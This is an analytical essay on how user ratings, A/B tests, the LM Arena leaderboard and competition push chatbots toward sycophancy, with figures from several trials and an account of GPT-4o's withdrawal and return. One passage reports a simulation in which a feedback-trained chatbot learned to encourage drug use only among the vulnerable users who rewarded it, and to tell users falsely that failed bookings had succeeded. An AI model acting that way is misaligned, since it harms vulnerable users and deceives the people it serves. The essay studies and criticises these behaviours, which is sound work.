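After each item, the reflective self wants more with probability q, and the impulsive self insists on more with probability p. An item that the reflective self wants is worth v on average. Every item also costs W, the value of what the user could be doing instead. For a user who visits, the expected figures are

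session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each line comes from the part of the session the user wanted, and the second from staying too long. If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away. The table uses invented values, with W = 1 and v = 1.4.

| Version | q | p | Session length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
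| More worthwhile | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0 |

The second and third versions both lengthen sessions by 20%, but one raises the user's benefit by a fifth and the other halves it. An A/B test of session length could not distinguish them. Even a company that only wants to make its users happy can miss this difference if it assumes that people want whatever they do.

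In this model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, which partly supports Slingshot's preference for return visits over long conversations. But the user keeps visiting until the benefit reaches zero and then abruptly quits, so retention would stay high while most of the benefit disappeared. The model also leaves out the possibility that using a product changes how much people want it later, which may matter a good deal for chatbots.

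### Approval of flattering answers

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how people rated flattery and how it affected them. In one experiment, 800 American adults each recalled a real conflict, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version that affirmed what they had done or one that disapproved.

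People who talked to the flattering version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They were also more convinced they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologize or make amends, by about half a point. A company that chose between these versions by users' quality ratings or their intention to return would have picked the flattering one.

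Two further experiments, with 1,605 people, used imagined conflicts in which an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong. The effects on judgment were larger. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a disapproving answer apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

These experiments probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary flattery, because they had no neutral chatbot for comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in a preprint of the article that they told the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from condemnation. They also chose ambiguous conflicts for the live conversations, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. They measured what participants intended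 to do after a single conversation, not what they did later.

A friendly tone did not explain the results. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, a warm, informal style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A company could in principle keep the friendly manner and drop the automatic agreement, although the earlier experiments on warm retraining suggest that training a chatbot to be warm can also make it more likely to agree with users.

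Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral version and ran a longer test. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it in twelve sessions over three weeks.

Compared with people who had the neutral version, those with the sycophantic one found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant difference in emotional well-being or in time spent with other people.

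The likely explanation is that friends and family compared less favorably with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot. With the sycophantic chatbot, this gap was only 0.13 points.

The result calls for some caution because social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The researchers also chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery should do the most harm. However, three weeks is too short to show whether the effect grows.

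### Four weeks of daily use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. Each condition combined one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one of three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). The engaging voice was more expressive and emotionally responsive, so comparing the two voices is the closest the trial came to testing a personality.

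The assigned version clearly affected how much people used ChatGPT. Average use was 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. The differences in well-being were tiny. At the same daily use, people with the engaging voice scored 0.03 lower than text users on loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4) and 0.11 lower on emotional dependence (on a scale from 1 to 5). The neutral voice gave similar results. Assigning personal topics raised loneliness by 0.03 and lowered dependence by 0.06, compared with letting people choose their topics.

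Even these figures aren't purely the effects of random assignment, because the researchers adjusted for minutes of use, which the voices themselves affected. If the engaging voice kept some people talking longer, and talking longer made them lonelier, the adjustment would have removed that harm from the estimate.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. This finding attracted the most concern, but it is a correlation. As with Ash's heaviest users, nobody assigned these people to use the chatbot more, so the extra use may not have caused the difference. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

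Later observational work hasn't settled whether chatbot use affects well-being. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed continuing chatbot users twice. It found no significant direct link between how intensely people used a chatbot at the first survey and their well-being at the second, but it did report an indirect link through less contact with other people.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested personality more directly. They varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user, for example by simulating emotion, claiming experiences of its own or showing personal interest. They adjusted this trait by degrees, adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity or subtracting it. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings, to talk with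 the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grown to like the colder ones. They rated the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

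Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with a relationship-seeking version were about 6 points sadder when their conversations ended, averaged over the month, and this difference grew. By the end, they were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. But their emotional health was no better or worse, with an estimated effect of 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05).

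A month-long A/B test would therefore give a company more reliable ratings, because much of the early appeal would have worn off by then. It might still mislead a company that measured return visits, since attachment could keep people coming back to the relationship-seeking version even as they enjoyed it less. The trial can't show whether attachment or declining enjoyment would affect return visits more, because its schedule fixed how often people talked to the chatbot.

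Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate setting, 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Kirk and colleagues placed the median model released in 2025 at 0.28. A company that started there and raised engagement in small steps, as Meta did, would probably move toward 0.5, where attachment was also highest.

About 45% of people came to like the chatbot more and to feel sadder at parting from it, which could simply mean they valued it. Another 23% grew sadder at parting but liked it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependence. They estimated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, one more would show this pattern. "Dependence" may be too strong a word, though, because much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

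### Harm that an average hides

Small average effects can hide serious harm to a few people. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of that content, so a change in the chatbot's personality might hardly affect most people but greatly affect these few.

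Suppose that a new personality raises well-being by 1 point on a 100-point scale for 98% of users, and lowers it by 20 points for the other 2%. The average change is

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = +0.58 points.

The company would record an improvement even though, with 100 million users, 2 million people would be much worse off. The average would stay positive unless those people lost more than 49 points each.

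Counting large declines might not reveal the problem either, because people's well-being goes up and down anyway. Suppose these ordinary changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. About 9.1% of users would decline by 20 points or more over the test with the old personality, and about 8.9% with the new one. The rate is lower with the new personality because the small gain for the majority prevents slightly more large declines than the harm to the minority adds. The company might conclude that the new personality was safer.

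The harm becomes obvious if the company knows in advance which users to look at. A test with 10,000 people in each arm would include about 200 of the vulnerable users in each. These two groups would differ by 20 points, with a standard error of 1.5. A good idea of who might be at risk would help the company more than adding users to the test.

Fang and colleagues found that people who had used companion chatbots before ended the month more dependent on ChatGPT, which suggests one group to watch. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that their main effects were no stronger in people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice.

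Training on user feedback could make matters worse, because the model itself may learn to recognize vulnerable users. This happened in a 2024 simulation by Williams and Carroll. In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage only the 2% who rewarded encouragement with a thumbs-up. In another, a booking tool failed, and the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded.

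The obvious remedies did not work well. Adding safety examples hardly reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. When the researchers filtered out conversations that a second model judged harmful, the booking chatbot lied less but began to talk users out of booking. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and none for the therapy model trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable. A sycophancy test of the kind OpenAI promised after April 2025 might therefore miss a model that flatters only a few people.

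The simulated users were quite simple. But the trials with real people don't rule out such targeting, because they used fixed versions that didn't learn from participants' reactions.

### Is it paternalistic to overrule users?

One could object that people should have the chatbot they like. Adults are entitled to prefer sympathy to advice, and a company that withholds a popular personality for their own good is replacing their values with its own. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that what a person wants on reflection is what they actually prefer, but someone who plans to study all evening and happily chats instead hasn't obviously made a mistake.

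The trials give this objection some support. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. In the longer trials, neither sycophantic nor relationship-seeking chatbots measurably reduced emotional well-being. A critic named Meng also warned, in an exchange with Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, that removing sycophancy could make chatbots seem less empathetic and less usable (quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says, 2026).

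The case for intervening is stronger when a choice rests on a misunderstanding, as when someone wants a frank opinion and gets flattery, than when someone wants comfort and knowingly gets it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. The fading ratings in the trial by Kirk and colleagues are also hard to dismiss as an outsider's view of what is good for people, since they are the users' own later judgments.

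An A/B test is also a poor way to respect people's choices, because users don't choose which version they get. If a company had made the sycophantic version its default because most people preferred it, it would have overruled the 45% who preferred one of the others. Letting users choose between personalities would be less paternalistic, but it wouldn't protect people who are drawn to a version that harms them.

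On this evidence, a company has good reason to let users decide how warm a chatbot should be, and much less reason to flatter them in ways they mistake for honest opinion. To distinguish the warmth users want from such flattery, it has to measure more than ratings and return visits. OpenAI did not need a rival to learn how to do this, because its employees helped write up the trial by Fang and colleagues, which measured loneliness and dependence and appeared a month before the company launched HH.

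## Rival companies competing on the same measure: the LM Arena leaderboard and OpenAI's "code red"

As the example of twenty candidates showed, rivals add most when they judge by different criteria. AI companies may share an idea of a good chatbot despite having separate owners and staff, because many of them compete for places in one public ranking, LM Arena. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive named the ranking as a target after Google had pulled ahead.

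### How votes become a ranking

LM Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

Counting each model's wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of the ranking, LM Arena instead uses a Bradley-Terry model, which finds the set of scores that best accounts for which models beat which. If one model leads another by d points, the chance that a voter prefers it (ignoring ties) is

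P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51%.

Companies run much the same comparison in private. OpenAI tests its models on pairs of answers and calls the result a "win rate". *CharacterFlywheel* reports that Meta's researchers also used Bradley-Terry models to learn from their annotators' rankings. An LM Arena score is roughly an internal win rate measured against other companies' models. The voters may not be the company's own customers, and they see two answers side by side, which chatbot users normally don't. But both measures record which answer people like, with no later check on whether it helped them.

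### How OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices

The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) described how OpenAI used such comparisons. Its sources included unnamed people who had worked on the models. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on data distilled from their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

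According to the Journal, early versions with heavy LUPO training improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But when the company anonymously put one on LM Arena, it did far better than expected. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024 and topped the ranking with record scores. It also increased the number of daily users, which one person who worked on it called a "wow" bump.

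This success encouraged engineers to keep relying on user signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. So when OpenAI added thumbs-up ratings to the training in April 2025, it had already trained the model heavily to please people.

A model that wins more votes but gets no better at science has not necessarily become worse. Most people ask a chatbot for things like help with an email, where clarity and tone matter more than physics. But OpenAI could easily have mistaken its LM Arena result for independent confirmation. The voters judged in the same way as the users whose choices had trained the model, so the ranking probably shared the training's errors, as HH's A/B test later would.

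### From "code orange" to "code red"

OpenAI uses color codes to tell staff that a problem comes before other work. In spring 2025 it declared a "code orange" over sycophancy and assigned more people to the problem. In October it declared another to speed up ChatGPT's growth. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the goal was to increase daily users by 5%.

Google was the main reason for the change of emphasis. Its image generator became popular in August, and its Gemini app briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store. In November its new model, Gemini 3, passed OpenAI's on LM Arena. At the start of December, Altman declared a "code red" and told employees to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) adds that the company postponed advertising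 and shopping features it had been counting on for revenue.

Altman wrote in his memo that the top priority was to improve the model through "better use of user signals". For example, he wrote, OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. The Journal reports that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals and could now benefit from the other effects.

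An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing to make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable. OpenAI also said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

These assurances may well be accurate. "Better use" of user signals could include filtering out votes for flattery, and the memo is not evidence that ChatGPT became more sycophantic afterward. But Altman responded to Google's success by asking the company to get more out of the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and he took the target from a ranking that his competitors were also trying to win. When it lost ground, OpenAI could have asked instead whether there was a better way to judge a chatbot.

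The pressure may also have affected the timing of releases. According to the Journal, some employees asked for more time to improve GPT-5.2, but executives overruled them, and OpenAI released it that month. Kahn and colleagues report that Fidji Simo, who led the company's products, told reporters the date was not directly related to the code red, though she said the extra resources had helped.

### Meta's Llama 4 entry

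Meta went further in April 2025 and entered a model that it had tuned for the people voting. When it launched Llama 4 Maverick, it advertised a score of 1417 on LM Arena. The announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, attributed this score to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version that anyone could download.

The experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 ranked second, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LM Arena published more than 2,000 of that version's contests, which showed that its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd when LM Arena later tested it. Scores in that part of the ranking were close together, so quality probably fell less than the thirty-place drop suggests.

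LM Arena can also adjust its scores for length and formatting, a method it calls style control. With this adjustment, the experimental version fell only to fifth. Voters seem to have liked something else about it too, perhaps its tone.

LM Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, and that Meta had labeled the entry experimental. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

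People usually describe the episode as cheating, but we can also learn about personality from it. Meta had a version that voters loved and still released a different one, so it evidently had some other standard for the product, even though it used the voters' standard to advertise it.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested at least 27 variants on LM Arena under anonymous names before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate ranking for questions about images. Google tested 10. A company could see how each variant scored and publish only the best result. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer that competes in the same ranking, so they had a stake in the findings, but they had data on 243 models and about two million contests.

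*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated how much a company gains by choosing the best of several variants. Its figures are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LM Arena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. LM Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in.

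Singh and colleagues ran a small but more informative test on the real site. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LM Arena correctly replied that this difference was within the margin of error. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so voters probably preferred one variant to the other.

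The two sides were partly arguing about different things, as an example with invented numbers shows. A company tests 27 variants with about 1,000 votes each, which gives each score a standard error of about 11 points. Voters' true opinions of the variants also differ, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(11² + 15²), or 18.6 points, and the highest of the 27 will on average be about two standard deviations, or 37 points, above the mean. Roughly 13 of those points are luck, the same winner's curse that inflated Slingshot's gains, and would disappear with fresh votes. The other 24 reflect voters' real preference for this variant.

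In its defense, LM Arena addresses the 13 points but regards the 24 as a benefit. The Decoder reported that it told critics that if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". Whether it is depends on how well people's votes match their interests, and the trials of sycophantic chatbots suggest that the two can differ on personal matters.

Access to voters' questions may also help a company without making its model better at much else. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all LM Arena's data. When they raised the share of LM Arena data in a small model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but other tasks showed limited benefit. LM Arena replied that this test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so it doesn't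 show how far the model would have climbed in the live ranking. Still, the early versions of GPT-4o showed a similar pattern, gaining with voters but hardly at all in science.

### The leaderboard in late 2026

LM Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, and its annualized revenue has passed $100 million, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Much of the money comes from companies that it ranks. It sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its visitors (The Next Web, 2026). Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. Several rivals therefore pay the same supplier to learn what the same voters like, though this doesn't mean that the scores are for sale.

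The rules have become stricter since Llama 4. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, allows any developer to test several unreleased variants anonymously and see the results in private. OpenAI tested GPT-5 this way under the name "summit", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). After release, a score stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which addresses the problem of luck. A developer that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the model being tested is the one it will release, and LM Arena removes the model if the two differ. However, developers may choose the system prompt for a public model's test, so its manner on LM Arena can still differ from that in the company's own app.

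Only 26 points separated the first and tenth models in the week ending November 22, 2026, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology site. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth with 1511, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, and the tenth model had 1501. By the formula above, voters would prefer the first model to the tenth only about 54% of the time. The 24 points gained from private testing in the example would have moved the seventh model into a tie for first. When models are this close in ability, a modest change in tone can plausibly decide their order, so companies have a strong incentive to tune it.

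In October 2026, LM Arena added an alignment ranking alongside its preference ranking. It covers whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. OpenAI's models did best in the first results, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Five weeks later, Anthropic had five of the top eight places in the preference ranking, as IT之家 reported. A second criterion can evidently produce quite a different order. But the alignment ranking doesn't cover flattery, and if every company watches it, it becomes another shared criterion.

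### Why rivalry can make a shared measure stronger

Competition might push companies toward flattery that none would choose without rivals. In an invented example, two chatbot companies share 100 million users, who each bring in $1 a year. A company that makes its chatbot flattering takes 10 million users from a candid rival, but loses $5 million through complaints and damaged trust. The table shows the first company's yearly income in millions of dollars.

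| | Rival is candid | Rival flatters |
|---|---|---|
| Company is candid | 50 | 40 |
| Company flatters | 55 | 45 |

The company earns $5 million more by flattering users, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both flatter and earn $45 million each, but they would have earned $50 million each if both had stayed candid. A single owner of both chatbots would keep them candid because it gains nothing by moving users from one to the other. Similarly, American radio owners that still had competitors rearranged their stations mainly to take listeners from those competitors.

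The example works only if flattery moves users between companies without attracting many new ones. If flattery also made people use chatbots more, as HH's test results suggest it might, a single owner would be tempted to use it too. If enough users left a flattering chatbot for a candid one, competition would discourage flattery. But gains from flattery show up on ranking sites and in daily-use figures within days, whereas users may take months to notice that a chatbot agrees with everything.

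Companies also come to resemble one another because people change jobs. *CharacterFlywheel* lists two authors now at OpenAI and one at xAI, and notes that they did the work at Meta. Simo was a Meta executive before she led OpenAI's products. These moves don't prove that OpenAI or xAI adopted Meta's methods, and new staff can also bring warnings about what went wrong. But the companies' criteria are hard to treat as independent when the same people help set them and Meta has published its method for anyone to copy.

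### Companies that sell to businesses

Competition has also rewarded qualities other than pleasing the user, because some AI companies earn most of their money from businesses. A business that buys a coding tool can check whether the code runs. The manager who pays for the tool is often not the person who uses it, so flattering the user does less to win the sale.

Anthropic has done particularly well in this market. Kahn and colleagues report that in late 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated Anthropic's share of business spending at 40% and OpenAI's at 27%. OpenAI disputed the figures and noted that Menlo invests in Anthropic. But by August 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). The article credits Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, with much of the company's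 appeal to developers.

CTech reports that Simo told OpenAI employees that Anthropic's progress should be a wake-up call and urged them to win back developers and business customers. This is closer to what Hayek had in mind, because a company with a different idea of what to sell succeeded and a larger rival changed course in response. OpenAI could have run A/B tests on ChatGPT's users for years without learning as much, since most of those users were not the customers it was losing.

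Anthropic sells to businesses but also competes for votes on LM Arena. Its Claude Fable 5 led the leaderboard in early September 2026 with 1507 points, two ahead of another Claude model, a gap well within the margin of error, according to IT之家. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic instructs in its own app to push back and not to ask users to stay, was third. A company can apparently do well with voters without making its chatbot clingy, although LM Arena may have tested the model under different instructions.

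Business customers also care mainly about work. They will notice if a model invents a figure in a report or breaks their software, so a developer that depends on them has good reason to prevent both. These customers have much less reason to ask how the same model talks to a lonely teenager.

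## GPT-4o's replacement, return and retirement: choosing among one company's personalities

People who dislike a chatbot's manner can switch to another company's chatbot, or choose a different personality if their current company offers several. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI added four optional personalities to ChatGPT: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. On the same day, it made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o. The new personalities did not satisfy people who wanted GPT-4o back, and many of them protested.

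### What users said they had lost

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But many users found it cold. Common complaints were shorter answers, a more formal tone and tighter message limits, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*. OpenAI also gave no notice. Willison (2025) pointed out that the older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, and old conversations opened in the new model.

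The protesters posted on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and some 6% did both. In one of the posts about work, a creative professional called it a business partner. Many users also objected to losing the ability to choose between models, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

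Lai calls the loss of choice a key catalyst of the protest, but the study can only show that certain kinds of language appeared together. The posts are good evidence of what the protesters cared about, but they came from just 381 accounts, so they are poor evidence of how many users agreed.

Users may also have been wrong about what had changed. Most described a loss of warmth, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a 2026 clinical assessment of successive GPT models, reached a different conclusion.

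### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people have two basic responses when an organization's performance declines. They can leave ("exit") or complain in the hope of changing it ("voice"). OpenAI faced both in August 2025. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some subscribers canceled and that complaints filled a Reddit question-and-answer session with Sam Altman.

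Altman soon promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By August 12 it was available by default to all paying users. Free users did not get it back, although some had presumably liked it as much. Complaints seem to have worked best for people whose departure would have cost OpenAI money, so the possibility of leaving may have helped even those who stayed.

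On August 15, OpenAI also made GPT-5's default personality warmer, adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question". OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* attribute the change to user feedback and report that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. OpenAI learned something important about its users without a rival's help, but from a protest rather than an A/B test, whose averages could easily have hidden how strongly a small group felt.

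These users could move to Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude and copy over their instructions and old conversations, but they couldn't take GPT-4o, which belonged to OpenAI. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users tried to recreate their companion on another service, according to earlier research that Lai describes. That may work when a personality comes mostly from instructions and shared history, but less well when much of it comes from training.

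### The second withdrawal

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. According to the company, newer models now had better personalities and more controls, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI said that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people used.

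The 0.1% figure probably understates how much people wanted GPT-4o, because free users could not choose it. If 5% of all users paid, for example, 0.1% of everyone would be 2% of those who had the option. Nick Turley also confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT might override a user's choice of model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, the kind for which many people wanted GPT-4o.

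In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated that the tiny share of ChatGPT users who used GPT-4o came to about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The Times reported that ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of daily users in 2025, so the true number may have been several times higher.

OpenAI may have had a stronger reason that it left out of the announcement. Wu notes that the company had earlier said GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, and that an employee had publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned". OpenAI had good reason to withdraw GPT-4o if it was harming people, however popular it was, but if the only problem was the cost of supporting a model few people chose, the company might have charged those people more. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

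Some users tried to build their own replacement through OpenAI's API, which lets outside developers use its models. But on February 17, OpenAI removed the API version that had followed ChatGPT's later updates. According to Wu, the most recent fixed version of GPT-4o still available there dates from November 2024. People who had become attached to the model's manner in 2025 could therefore use only an earlier version, which OpenAI still controlled and which might not behave as they remembered.

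### Being assigned a personality and choosing one

By November 2025, ChatGPT's personality menu had grown to eight styles, including Friendly, Candid and Efficient. In December OpenAI added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. The menu now has Default and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Subscribers can also write up to 5,000 characters of their own instructions, which gives them more freedom than the menu does.

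Unlike people in an A/B test, users who choose a personality from a menu know they have alternatives and can change their minds, but the company still decides which personalities to offer.

Experiments can also interfere with choices that people have already made. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened one model's default thinking time after observing that users preferred faster answers. It mistakenly also shortened the Extended setting, which people select when they want more thorough answers, and did not fix this until February 4. The setting concerned thinking time, not personality, but a company could just as easily alter a personality that someone had deliberately chosen.

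Most people are still likely to get the company's default personality. In *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*, Gangwar (2026) observes that many users probably never change it. Suppose 70% of users would rate the default 8 out of 10, while the other 30% would rate it 5 but would rate another available personality 8. With only the default, the average rating is 7.1. It would rise to 8 if all the dissatisfied users switched to the personality they prefer, but only to 7.19 if one in ten did.

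OpenAI changed the default's manner repeatedly in 2026, as its release notes record.

| Date | Change to the default |
|---|---|
| January 22 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more conversational |
| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more measured and grounded |
| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| May 5 | GPT-5.5 Instant takes over, with fewer unnecessary follow-up questions and gratuitous emoji |
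| June 24 | GPT-5.5 Instant gets better at giving advice and adapting to objections |

The March change is encouraging because teasers are an obvious way to keep people talking, and OpenAI chose to reduce them. The June change is harder to judge. OpenAI announced on X that the model was now "more fun to talk to", but in its release notes it emphasized that the model should adapt when users push back instead of repeating itself. That helps when the user is right but could be sycophantic when the user is wrong. OpenAI reported a sycophancy result in its note on GPT-5's warmer personality but not in the June note. The newer GPT-5.6 Luna became the default for free users in August, and GPT-6 reached ordinary chats in October.

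A menu also makes it harder for a company to learn how a personality affects people. If users who choose Friendly return more often than those who choose Efficient, the style may be the cause, or Friendly may have attracted people who already liked chatting. The company could instead suggest Candid to a random group of users and let them decide. Suppose the suggestion raises the share of people using Candid from 5% to 15%, and retention across the whole group by 0.2 percentage points. If the suggestion affects retention only by getting people to switch, the estimated effect on those who switched because of it is 0.2/0.10, or 2 percentage points. The company would learn something close to what an A/B test shows while still letting people choose.

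### Tone or judgment?

Under OpenAI's published rules, users can adjust how ChatGPT communicates but not what it can do or which safety rules it follows. According to OpenAI's help page on personalities, a chosen style may not affect emails or code that the user asks for. ChatGPT also has separate controls for traits such as warmth, but according to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, turning warmth down should leave an answer just as long and complete.

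Most of OpenAI's sample answers fit this description. When asked whether ants farm fungi, every personality says yes, with more or fewer jokes. But the distinction between tone and judgment is less clear for personal questions. When a user asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message, Professional and Candid both say they probably are. Efficient gives a somewhat different judgment, that nobody can conclude anything from an hour's silence.

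OpenAI also describes Candid as pointing out risks and gaps, and recommends it for testing plans "where sugarcoating would get in the way". Candid might therefore point out flaws in a business plan that another personality would not mention, in which case people who never open the menu may miss criticism they need. If the default would point out the same flaws, Candid mostly changes the wording. It isn't clear from OpenAI's sample answers which is true, since the company chose them to illustrate the styles and none involves a seriously bad plan. One way to find out would be to give every personality the same flawed plans and count the flaws each one mentions.

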